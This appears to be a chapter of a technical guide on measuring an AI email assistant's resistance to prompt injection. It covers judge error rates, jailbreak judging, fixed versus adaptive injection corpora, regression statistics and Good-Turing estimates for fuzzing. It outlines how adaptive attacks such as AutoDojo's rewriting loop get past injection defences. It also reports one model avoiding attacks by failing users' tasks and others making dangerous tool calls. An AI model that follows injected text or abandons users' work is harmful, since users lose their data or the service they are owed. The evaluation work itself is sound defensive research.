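Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed failures are among the runs that passed. Only five of the 9,855 unflagged runs are failures, so a review of 1,000 of them would probably find none. The team has to produce failures on purpose, for example by running the assistant without its defences. If the judge catches 30 of 50 such failures, its estimated sensitivity is 60%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 74%. To keep the total chance of error at 5%, the team can allow 2.5% each for the runs and the sensitivity. The upper bound on the failure rate from 300 clean runs then rises from 1.7% to 2.7%.

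Resampling is another way to include both kinds of uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. In each of 10,000 rounds, the analysis drew a new sample of papers and new values for the two accuracy rates, then applied the correction. The paper warns that the correction assumes the same error rates for all 65,704 pairs.

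### A judge's error rates can change

That assumption is especially doubtful in fuzzing. A judge may catch 60% of the failures caused by paraphrased injections but only 30% of those caused by a family that nobody has labelled. For the unlabelled family, the bound from 300 clean runs would be 3.3% instead of 1.7%, and the results would not show the difference.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives evidence that judges do worse on attacked models. People labelled 6,642 replies that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, all from four open models. They considered only 22% of these replies harmful, according to the paper's counts (the percentages printed beside the counts appear to be swapped). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the model.

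The main result understates how accurate judges are in general, because the sample contains only replies that one judge had already flagged. The sample also cannot be used to estimate the judges' overall sensitivity, because nobody labelled the unflagged replies. But the false alarms clearly affected comparisons between attacks. Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a prompt, had the highest apparent success rate in one comparison and the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

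The judge's error rates can also depend on the system under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared how well judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's $Se + Sp - 1$ was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. The correction divides by this value, so a small value magnifies every error. In one subject, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The email team would take the same risk if it applied labels from version 4.1 of the assistant to version 4.2.

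*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that model judges wrongly accepted 12.4% of failed attempts at tasks no other agent had solved, compared with 23–26% of failed attempts at tasks at least one other agent had solved. Much of the difference may be due to the mix of tasks, since the effect roughly halved after adjustment for agent and benchmark.

A judge can be tested on new families without labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) translates or paraphrases the material and checks whether the verdict stays the same. If the verdict changes, the judge has made an error, but the test doesn't show which verdict was wrong, and a judge that is always wrong would pass.

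### One request, a hundred replies and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared judges of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They used 50 requests from AdvBench and three small open models. The first judge was a keyword match that counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success for the attacker. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences, and the third was the model Qwen3-30B, given written criteria for how specific and convincing the answer was.

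One experiment used no attack prompt. It sent each request unchanged 100 times to Llama 2 at temperature 0.8, the default of the software that served the model, and counted a request as broken if the judge accepted at least one reply. The keyword match counted 100% of requests as broken, the classifier 80% and the model judge 50%. An author who read replies put the figure at about 42%, but describes this as an informal, subjective observation. With a single reply per request, all three judges had given 0%.

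Keyword matching counted incoherent replies as successful attacks because they contained words from the request, and repetition multiplied these mistakes. If a judge's false alarms are independent, they accumulate over repeated replies just as successful attacks do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a false-alarm rate of 1% would mark 39.5% of requests as broken within 50 replies, even if the model never failed. A rate of 5% would mark over 99% as broken within 100 replies, yet could easily go unnoticed in a test with one reply for each of 50 requests.

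The repeated requests probably exposed some real failures, since the model judge and the manual reading largely agreed. The number is uncertain because nobody labelled the replies independently.

The choice of judge also changed which attacks looked most dangerous. These are the average success rates over the three models:

| Attack | Keyword match | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
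| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the final replies to translated requests and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The model judge was therefore more accurate on those replies, but neither it nor the classifier was always stricter than the other. The model judge, Qwen3-30B, also had a further weakness because it helped write the persuasive prompts that it then ranked first.

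Rankings also depended on the number of attempts. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request beat nested fiction by 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack had five separate searches and nested fiction had one reply. When the rewriting attack had one search and nested fiction had five replies, nested fiction won by 66% to 16%. The numbers of searches and replies changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

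### Why a judge should read the same run more than once

When the email assistant passes on one run and fails on the next, the difference may come from the judge. To find out, the team can store the record of each run and apply the model judge to it several times. If the verdicts on the same record differ, that variation must come from the judge, and a person can review the record.

A judge's verdicts on the same run sometimes vary little. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 judge 774 agent runs eight times each. The judge gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of the runs, and about 2.3% of individual verdicts differed from the majority for their run.

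Close comparisons are less stable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older models 50 times which of two good answers was better, and on average 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority. Some of this disagreement arose because the order of the answers changed at random. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed on an identical rerun, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. Switching to another judge moved the overall score by up to four points.

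The team must also decide how to combine the verdicts. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, count a jailbreak as successful only if it is judged harmful in all ten readings, which lowered measured success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. This rule suits someone who wants to be sure that an attack works, but in an assurance claim it can make the model look safer than it is, because a judge that detects a failure in 90% of independent readings would detect it in all ten only 35% of the time.

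### Majority votes and shared errors

A majority vote makes verdicts steadier but not necessarily more accurate. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 readings usually matched the majority of 50, but the majority of 50 may itself be wrong. If the judge flags a certain kind of failure in 30% of independent readings, a majority of 11 will flag it only 8% of the time, so voting misses more of these failures than a single reading does.

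*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that the errors of repeated votes by the same Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. Using five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Different models share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human labels as the reference. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which gives a design effect of $1 + 8 \times 0.39 \approx 4.1$. Nine votes were therefore equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and the best single model did about as well as the panel. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent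 ones, and varying the model family, the prompt style or the training seed did not remove the shared errors.

The email team would probably gain more from combining judges that work differently. An injection cannot sway a mail-log search, but the search misses leaks that never pass through the mail tool, which a model judge can detect. A person can then review every run that either judge flags.

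## What does passing a fixed injection corpus show?

The email team's injection corpus consists of stored messages that each once made the assistant forward mail to an outsider. If version 4.2 does well on the corpus, the team has evidence that the old failures have not returned, but still knows little about how it handles other messages. In several studies, defences that stopped nearly all stored injections let many through after someone rewrote the injections to get past them.

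### What a fixed corpus does well

The team collects the messages in a fixed corpus once, and then only has to run them for each test. An adaptive attack, which a person or program revises in response to how the system behaves, can take many runs to produce a single injection. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, because covering all the cases would have cost too much.

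Even a fixed corpus can be expensive to run when the system behaves randomly, because every message needs repeated runs. Bhardwaj (2026) estimates in *AgentAssay* that complex agents would cost $5 to $15 a run, so each check of 50 scenarios with 100 runs per scenario would cost $25,000 to $75,000. The runs in the paper's own experiments were much simpler and cost about three cents each.

Fixed messages also make results comparable over time. An adaptive attack generates new injections for each version, so a higher success rate may only mean that the search went better. When human experts help write the attacks, others cannot easily repeat the test.

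A corpus is also the most direct way to detect when a known failure returns. If a repaired message starts failing again in 20% of runs, the team needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. If it fails in 5% of runs, the team needs 59 runs for the same chance.

A bad result on a fixed corpus is stronger evidence than a good one. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's stored attacks against the open model Gemma, and 39.5% succeeded. With spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so that the model can recognise it as data, 43.9% succeeded. These stored attacks are enough to show that spotlighting doesn't protect this agent, so no adaptive attack is needed.

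### Comparing failure rates instead of single passes

In an ordinary regression suite, each test runs once and any failure blocks the release. This works badly for the email assistant. If the corpus has 20 messages and the assistant fails on each one 10% of the time, a single run of the suite has an 88% chance of at least one failure. Most releases would be blocked, and the team would soon get used to rerunning the suite until it passed.

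Comparing the number of failures is better, but 20 runs are far too few. If version 4.2 is exactly as good as 4.1, it will have more failures in 39% of comparisons. If its failure rate has doubled to 20%, it will have no more failures than 4.1 in 25% of comparisons.

AgentAssay, Bhardwaj's testing framework, therefore compares rates statistically and allows a third verdict, inconclusive. Its definitions use pass rates, but they work the same way for failure rates. The team chooses a tolerated increase $\delta$, a significance level $\alpha$ and an accepted chance $\beta$ of missing an increase of size $\delta$. It then runs both versions and computes a p-value, the probability of seeing an increase at least as large as the observed one if the failure rate had not risen. The verdict is

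- **fail** if the p-value is below $\alpha$ and the observed increase is at least $\delta$
- **pass** if the p-value is $\alpha$ or higher and the team made enough runs to detect an increase of $\delta$ with probability $1-\beta$
- **inconclusive** in all other cases.

If $p_b$ is the old failure rate and $p_c = p_b + \delta$ the new one, the number of runs needed for each version is

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_b(1-p_b) + p_c(1-p_c)\bigr]}{\delta^2},$$

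where $z_q$ is the point below which a standard bell curve has a share $q$ of its area. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.10$, the squared bracket is about 8.56. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% therefore takes 215 runs of each version.

AgentAssay has a similar rule for judging one version against a fixed limit. The version passes if its whole 95% interval lies on the acceptable side of the limit, fails if the whole interval lies on the unacceptable side, and is otherwise inconclusive. With a limit of 15%, an observed failure rate of 10% is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs but a pass after 200.

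### How often does a real regression get through?

Suppose version 4.1 fails in 10% of runs on the corpus, the team tolerates an increase of ten percentage points, and it runs each version 215 times. The verdicts would then come out approximately as follows:

| True failure rate of version 4.2 | Pass | Inconclusive | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 95% | 5% | under 1% |
| 15% | 53% | 41% | 6% |
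| 20% | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 25% | under 1% | 8% | 92% |

If the failure rate has doubled, the suite returns "fail" only half the time. Bhardwaj claims to prove that this number of runs makes a "fail" verdict at least 90% likely, but the proof covers only the significance test. It leaves out the second condition, that the observed increase must be at least $\delta$. When the true increase is exactly $\delta$, the observed increase is smaller than $\delta$ about half the time. The formula does ensure that no more than about 10% of such regressions pass.

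The third verdict matters most when the team has made too few runs. With 100 runs of each version, the chance of detecting the doubled rate is only about 64%, so AgentAssay never returns a pass. A two-verdict suite that passed every version without a significant increase would pass the regressed version about 36% of the time.

The team can do better here with a simpler rule, which passes the new version only if a one-sided 95% upper bound on the increase in failure rate is below $\delta$. With 215 runs of each version, a new version with double the old failure rate passes 5% of the time instead of 10%, and an unchanged version still passes about 96% of the time. The rule also works without a guess about the old failure rate, which AgentAssay needs to decide whether the team has made enough runs.

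The team can save runs by comparing each message's results under the old version with its results under the new one. Repeating inputs added little to the estimate of the failure rate on injections in general, but a regression test concerns only the stored messages. Differences between those messages therefore add no noise, as long as both versions run every message equally often. If such differences account for 60% of the variance, the team needs 86 runs instead of 215. A test that pools all the runs, such as the Fisher test in AgentAssay, doesn't account for which message each run used, so it misses more regressions than a message-by-message comparison would.

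Small increases still take many runs to detect. A rise from 0.5% to 1% takes about 5,100 runs of each version, so a corpus of thoroughly repaired messages will reveal a complete relapse but not a slight one. Small increases can also add up: if each of five releases is three points worse than the last, all five may pass despite a total increase of 15 points, unless the team also compares each release with a fixed older version.

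Bhardwaj suggests halving the number of runs by reusing stored results for the old version. This is risky with a hosted model, because an unannounced update by the provider would look like an effect of the team's own changes. Running both versions in the same week, in mixed order, avoids the problem.

### AgentAssay's experiments did not contain a regression

Bhardwaj tested the framework with 7,605 runs on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in simulated shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The main results come from a comparison of several ways to check for a regression:

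| Method | New runs per check | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Stopping early | 22 | 0% |
| Stopping early, with fingerprints | 20 | 86% |
| Full system, with stored records | 0 | 94% |

A fingerprint is a list of numbers describing a run, such as the tools the agent called, the number of steps, the length of the output and the cost. The paper presents the 86% as a success where pass-or-fail testing has no power. But every agent passed every run in the comparison, so pass-or-fail testing was right to report no rise in failures. Experiments with deliberate regressions were still in preparation. Without them, the 86% is evidence that fingerprints are sensitive to changes in behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often they would reveal a harmful one. The paper also gives the figure as 79% elsewhere.

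The 22 runs are a best case for the same reason. The early-stopping method adds up the evidence after every run and stops once the evidence clearly favours one of two failure rates. Every run passed, so the method always stopped at the same point. For an agent that fails in either 10% or 20% of runs, the paper's formula gives an average of about 54 runs.

The full system needs no new runs because it analyses stored records of earlier ones. This can be useful for checking old behaviour against a new rule, but it cannot show how a new version behaves, as Bhardwaj acknowledges in the theory part. The three verdicts are worth adopting, but the experiments give no evidence yet that the rest of the system detects regressions, and Bhardwaj did not test it against attackers.

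### Why a pass is no guarantee against other attacks

Let $w$ be the share of future attacks that match a stored message, $p_C$ the failure rate on those attacks, and $p_N$ the failure rate on all others. The overall failure rate is

$$p = w\,p_C + (1-w)\,p_N.$$

More runs on the corpus improve the estimate of $p_C$ but give no information about $p_N$. Even if the team knew that $p_C$ was zero, it could conclude only that $p$ is at most $1-w$. If half of all attackers reused stored messages, the failure rate could still be as high as 50%. A random sample of future attacks would include stored and new messages in the right proportion, but a corpus contains only what somebody has already found or thought of. Attackers who know the corpus can also make $w$ as small as they like by avoiding its messages.

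Developers make the corpus less representative by repairing their system against it. The email team repairs only failures on stored messages, and stops when those messages pass. The same thing happens in research on defences. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found that developers had tested several defences mainly with one injected prompt, which asked the model to print a fixed phrase. When tested with more varied prompts, three defences reported as successful were vulnerable even to published attacks, and more so to adaptive ones. He, Wang and colleagues explain such results by noting that filters learn to recognise injections from a closed set of templates, and that developers who train the model itself to resist injections often use only a handful of handwritten ones.

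Published injections may also end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise the wording without resisting other injections any better. It is unclear how much this affects current results, and outsiders can rarely check what a model was trained on. The email team can partly test for this by paraphrasing its stored messages. If the paraphrases succeed much more often than the originals, the assistant has probably learned the original wording.

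A pass on one corpus does not even carry over to another. Dhouib and colleagues tested two open models without defences on three of them: InjecAgent, which has 1,054 prepared cases, AgentDojo, and AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. These are the attack success rates:

| Undefended model | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 1.0% | 39.5% | 53.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 26.7% | 11.7% | 17.6% |

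Someone who had only InjecAgent would choose Gemma as much the safer model, while someone who had either of the others would choose Nemotron. (The InjecAgent figures are for its basic attacks. A stronger version of those attacks succeeded even less often against Gemma.)

### When the corpus no longer finds anything

A corpus becomes saturated when current systems pass nearly all of it. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) ran AgentDojo's standard attack on its banking tasks against two undefended models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Neither carried out the injected task in any of 20 cases. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the same attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an older undefended model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

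A saturated corpus can still reveal a regression, because the failure rate has plenty of room to rise. But it can no longer show whether a new defence helps or which of two good systems is better. For example, any defence added to Claude Haiku 4.5 would appear to stop almost every attack.

The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. With 20 cases, the true rate could be as high as 13.9%. Fable 5 completed all of the users' tasks when no injection was present but none when there was one, so it avoided the attacks without doing the users' work. When Kodathala placed a gateway between the models and their tools, the gateway blocked seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes. The models had evidently acted on some injections, even though AgentDojo's check recorded no successes without the gateway.

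Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in none of 20 runs without spotlighting and two of 20 with it. Kodathala rightly treats this as a weak signal. If spotlighting made no difference, two successes among the 40 runs would both fall in the spotlighting group about a quarter of the time.

Other tests in the same paper were far from saturated. Kodathala gave 15 models eight scenarios based on real incidents with agents, and ran each scenario five times at different temperatures. Fourteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8, made the dangerous tool call at least once in two or more scenarios, while Fable 5 never made it.

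### From fixed to adaptive attacks

If a low failure rate reflects familiarity with the stored messages, the rate should rise when an attacker can revise them. It did rise when the US AI Safety Institute tailored its attacks. Other researchers have also compared stored and tailored attacks against specific defences.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on 100 InjecAgent cases with two small models. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence they tried on either model. One defence, a classifier that flags suspicious text, had caught 61% of the original injections but caught only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

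Zhan and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the agent and the defence, which outsiders do not have for a hosted model. Their result also combines two effects, a weak defence and a model that was more vulnerable than the stored attacks had shown. Against one of the agents, those attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time without any defence, so a weak defence alone cannot explain the increase to over 50%.

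Nasr, Carlini and colleagues went further in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). According to Ma and colleagues' summary, they assumed an attacker with access to the model's weights, a large computing budget and full knowledge of the defence, and brought the attack success rate against many published defences back above 90%. Ma and colleagues consider this a valuable worst-case test, but note that it is hard to reproduce or use on a large scale because people often helped to create the attacks.

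In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues compared fixed attacks with six adaptive attacks that needed no access to the model's internals. For each defence, they took the success rate of the most successful attack of each kind. With the small model Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Defences with low rates under fixed attacks had rates of up to 50.0% under adaptive ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average increase was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points.

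The comparison exaggerates the difference by an unknown amount, because the adaptive attacks were tested on 40 cases from what the paper calls a "vulnerable subset". A 50% rate there is 20 broken cases. If the adaptive attacks could break none of the other 380, their rate on the full set would be only 4.8%. The true rate is probably well above that, but it cannot be calculated from this study. Taking the best of six attacks on 40 cases also inflates the adaptive figures somewhat.

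### AutoDojo

AutoDojo, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues built on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, automates adaptive testing without access to the model's internals. Its procedure resembles the fuzzing loop:

1. The tester chooses an attacker's goal and a place for the injection, such as a hotel review, and tries some injections from earlier attacks.
2. Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the five best injections with their scores and considers why they worked or failed.
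3. It writes a new injection, by revising or combining earlier ones or by trying a different strategy.
4. The defended agent handles several user requests that lead it to the injection. The score is the number of requests on which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.
5. After six rounds, AutoDojo returns the best new injection.

The attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and learns only how often each injection succeeded. Even so, success rates rose for most defences that had stopped the standard AgentDojo attack:

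| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | GPT-4o-mini | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| DRIFT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The first three defences try to detect injected instructions in the text that the agent reads, and an injection written to look like ordinary data can get past them. DRIFT limits the agent's tool calls to a plan based on the user's request, and it resisted injections better. So did CaMeL and ROPE, which track where information comes from and restrict what outside text can influence. These defences do not depend on recognising an injection, so rewording one should not help the attacker as long as the rules are correct. However, on four of the five models, CaMeL reduced the number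 of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence did.

Attack success also depends on how the user words the request. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user specified the action and its details, and in 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever some document said. If the user in every test case asks the email assistant to summarise new mail, the results could therefore greatly underestimate the risk to users who ask it to deal with their inbox.

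### When an adaptive attack fails

AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the fixed attack, especially against weak defences. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a rule that the final injection must differ from all the starting ones. Real attackers have no such rule, so they would keep an old injection that works. A tester should therefore run both kinds of attack and keep whichever injection does better against each target. The tester should then measure that injection again with fresh runs, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

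A low success rate may also mean only that the attack was weak. Ma and colleagues ran four earlier adaptive attacks against GPT-4o-mini with the same number of runs as AutoDojo. Against DataFilter, the best of the four succeeded 5.7% of the time, while AutoDojo reached 33.4%. A team that relied on the earlier attacks would have measured about a sixth of the success rate that AutoDojo achieved. AutoDojo is not always the strongest attack, since one of the earlier four did better against DRIFT.

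Similar failures have occurred in image recognition. Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study that broke thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks.

Some recent defences do well in both kinds of test. He, Wang and colleagues trained a model to check each action against the user's request, and the six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time with one base model and 3.75% with the other. These averages match 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts (six attacks on 40 cases each). This is good evidence that the defence works against those six attacks. Dhouib and colleagues' defence cut the success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5% to 1.0% with Gemma, but their threat model covers only static attacks, whose wording does not depend on the model under attack. Their result therefore doesn't show how the defence would do against an attacker who revises the injection.

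An adaptive attack that succeeds shows what at least one attacker can do, but a failure is evidence only about that attack, with its starting injections, its number of rounds and the model that wrote the new injections. Even if 299 randomly chosen AutoDojo campaigns all failed, that would support a claim only about such campaigns, not about an attacker who uses a better model or continues for a seventh round.

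## Can a fuzzing campaign estimate what it has not found?

Suppose the email team's fuzzer has made 2,000 runs, each with a newly generated injection, and has recorded which tools the assistant called and in what order. Most of the tool-call sequences came up many times, but 12 came up only once. The team can divide 12 by 2,000 to estimate that the next run has a 0.6% chance of producing a new sequence. This works without a list of possible sequences or any idea of how common each one is, as long as the inputs keep coming from the same source. The estimate can therefore be far too low for a fuzzer that learns from its results, and it doesn't apply to attackers who work differently from the fuzzer.

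### Behaviours as species

Böhme compares a fuzzing campaign to an ecologist's survey of insects in a rain forest. The ecologist catches some insects, sorts them by species and draws conclusions about the whole forest from the catch. In Böhme's framework, STADS (software testing as discovery of species), each run is one insect, and the behaviour in that run is its species. For ordinary software, the species might be the path the run takes through the code. For the email assistant, it might be the sequence of tool calls.

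An ecologist can estimate roughly how many insect species are missing from a sample without catching every insect. If nearly all the insects caught belong to species that turned up dozens of times, any remaining species must be rare, but if most species turned up only once, another sample would probably contain many new ones. Böhme hypothesises that the rare behaviours a fuzzer has found are similarly a good guide to the ones it hasn't. He tested this on six open-source programs with the fuzzer AFL, in campaigns totalling 8.2 months, and the estimates became more accurate as the campaigns went on.

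### The Good-Turing estimate

The formula comes from wartime codebreaking. German naval operators chose a group of three letters from a book as part of the key for each Enigma message. Alan Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a group that the British had not yet seen. He and his assistant I. J. Good worked out an estimate, which Good published in 1953.

To see how it works, imagine that a tester makes $n+1$ independent runs and shuffles them. The last run shows a new species only if none of the other runs shows the same one, which makes it a singleton, a species that occurs exactly once. Any of the runs could have come last, so the chance that the last one is new equals the expected share of singletons among all the runs. One run more or less hardly changes this share, so the tester can calculate it from the $n$ runs already made. With $f_1$ singletons, the estimated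 probability that the next run shows something new is

$$\hat m = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

*Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, gives the exact relation behind this. If species $i$ has probability $p_i$, the chance that it is absent from $n$ runs and appears in the next is $p_i(1-p_i)^n$. The chance that it appears exactly once in $n+1$ runs is $n+1$ times as large. Adding up over all species gives

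$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1(n+1)]}{n+1}.$$

The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the estimate in a simplified simulation of the Enigma problem. Among 2,000 messages, 802 letter groups occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new group was 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a new group.

For the email assistant, the estimate is $12/2{,}000 = 0.6\%$, but the true value could be higher. The standard error is roughly $\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}/n$, where $f_2$ is the number of species that occurred exactly twice. If there were five of those, the standard error is 0.23 percentage points and the 95% upper limit is about 1.0%. That limit relies on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough with so few singletons. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that holds for any distribution, but its margin after 2,000 runs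 is more than four percentage points.

The 0.6% is the total probability of all unseen sequences. Their number is harder to estimate. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao, $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, gives a lower limit, which is about 14 in the example. If there are only 14 and they are equally rare, each turns up in about one run in 2,400, and the team would need about 1,700 further runs to find half of them. But there could also be thousands of sequences so rare that together they hardly add to the 0.6%. An attacker who can search for one of them may not care much how rarely the fuzzer would hit it.

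### From new behaviour to new failures

Three quantities are easy to confuse here:

- The residual risk $r$ is the probability that the next run reveals a failure not yet found.
- The discovery probability $m$ is the probability that the next run shows any new behaviour.
- The coverage rate $U$ is the expected number of new behaviours in the next run.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set them out as a chain:

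$$r \le m \le U.$$

The residual risk can't exceed the discovery probability if every new failure counts as new behaviour. The discovery probability can't exceed the coverage rate because a run that shows anything new has at least one new behaviour. Suppose one run in 100 shows something new, those runs contain three new behaviours on average, and one in ten of those runs reveals a new failure. Then the residual risk $r$ is 0.1%, the discovery probability $m$ is 1% and the coverage rate $U$ is 3%. If each run has exactly one behaviour, as when the whole tool-call sequence counts as one, $m$ and $U$ are equal.

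If the judge found no failures in the 2,000 runs, the zero-failure formula puts the rate of failures that the judge can detect below 0.15% with 95% confidence. This is a better bound than the Good-Turing figure, which is four times as high.

Good-Turing is more useful for failures that the judge might miss. If a person reviews one example of every observed tool-call sequence, the next run has about a 0.6% chance of producing a sequence that nobody has reviewed. Good-Turing can also estimate the chance of a new type of failure. If the campaign has found seven types and two of them occurred only once in 2,000 runs, the next run has about a 0.1% chance of failing in a new way, however often the known types recur.

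### A fuzzer that learns makes the estimate too low

The derivation assumed that the runs were interchangeable, which is true for a black-box fuzzer that mutates a fixed set of seed inputs and ignores the results. Greybox fuzzers violate this assumption because they use feedback from inside the system to add seeds, and each new seed changes the probabilities of what the fuzzer might find next.

Suppose one injection in 10,000 gets the assistant to open the calendar, and one in 100 of those runs ends in a leak. The fuzzer's chance of finding the leak is then one in a million per run. When an injection first opens the calendar, the fuzzer makes it a seed. If the fuzzer then picks this seed a tenth of the time, half of its mutants also open the calendar, and one in 100 of those runs still ends in a leak, the chance rises to one in 2,000. That is 500 times as high as before, but most of the runs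 used for the estimate took place before the change.

Statisticians call this adaptive bias. Böhme's first study found that the estimators did reasonably well with AFL despite it. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for black-box fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk in greybox campaigns. An engineer who stops when the estimate falls below the permitted risk might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach that level.

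Forecasts of later discoveries have the same problem. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, reduce it by working with short stretches of a campaign, during which the probabilities change little. They shuffle the runs within each stretch to remove the order in which the fuzzer learned, then calculate the coverage rate as if the runs came from a black-box fuzzer. These rates fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against campaign length on logarithmic scales, and the researchers extend that line to forecast later rates. On four of five programs, the error was at least ten times smaller than with a standard formula from ecology.

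### Dependent behaviours make it too high

The opposite error occurs when one run covers many new code elements. Lee and Böhme describe a hypothetical program that nearly always takes short paths. After 99 runs, only four elements have been covered exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate is 0.04. The 100th run enters a rarely used part of the program and covers about a thousand new elements. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is too high to be a probability and implausible even as a coverage rate.

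The thousand elements amount to one discovery, because a run that reaches the first also reaches the rest. Lee and Böhme therefore count the runs that contain at least one singleton, rather than the singletons. After 100 runs, three contain a singleton, so the estimate is 0.03. They adapted this method from Ma and Chao, who were inspired by a form of Chinese poem in which several rare characters may share a line.

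Lee and Böhme tested both estimates on eight real programs, using a fuzzer with its feedback switched off. They repeated each 24-hour campaign 20 times. To find the true discovery probability at any point, they doubled the number of runs and counted how many of the added runs covered something new. The median error of the new method was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. For the database program Sqlite3, the discovery probability fell to one in 1,000 after about six minutes. The new estimate reached this value after seven minutes, but Good-Turing took almost six hours. For the image library Libpng, where singletons rarely occurred together, the new method had hardly any advantage.

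For an assurance claim, an estimate that is too high is safer than one that is too low, because it leads to extra testing but doesn't make the system look better than it is. The new method removes most of this accidental safety margin. After an hour of one campaign on the font library Freetype2, 57 of the runs so far contained a singleton. The campaign then did as many runs again as in that whole hour, and 61 of them covered something new. The estimate was close but slightly too low, so a tester who needs an upper bound still has to add an allowance for sampling error.

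Even an accurate discovery probability can be a very loose bound on the risk of failure, because most new behaviour is harmless. In a separate experiment on four programs with known crashes, the new estimate averaged about 40 to 350 times the measured risk of a new crash, and the Good-Turing estimate about 125 to 3,600 times. The measured risk is itself rough, because it is based on four to six distinct crashes per program.

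### Both errors at once

A greybox campaign has both problems. Lee and Böhme compared three corrections on the same eight programs:

- The Reset estimator counts only singletons from the runs since the fuzzer last added a seed. It was too low by at least a factor of 100 on every program, and on average by a factor of about 2,600.
- The Mean Local estimator calculates a separate estimate for each seed, then averages them according to how often the fuzzer picks each seed. It was too high by a factor of about 70 on average.
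- The Mean Local estimator with the correction for dependence was too high by a factor of about 33. On Sqlite3 it was too high by a factor of only about two.

One reason for the remaining error is that greybox fuzzers keep adding seeds they have not yet mutated, and the formula gives each one a very high discovery probability until there are results for it.

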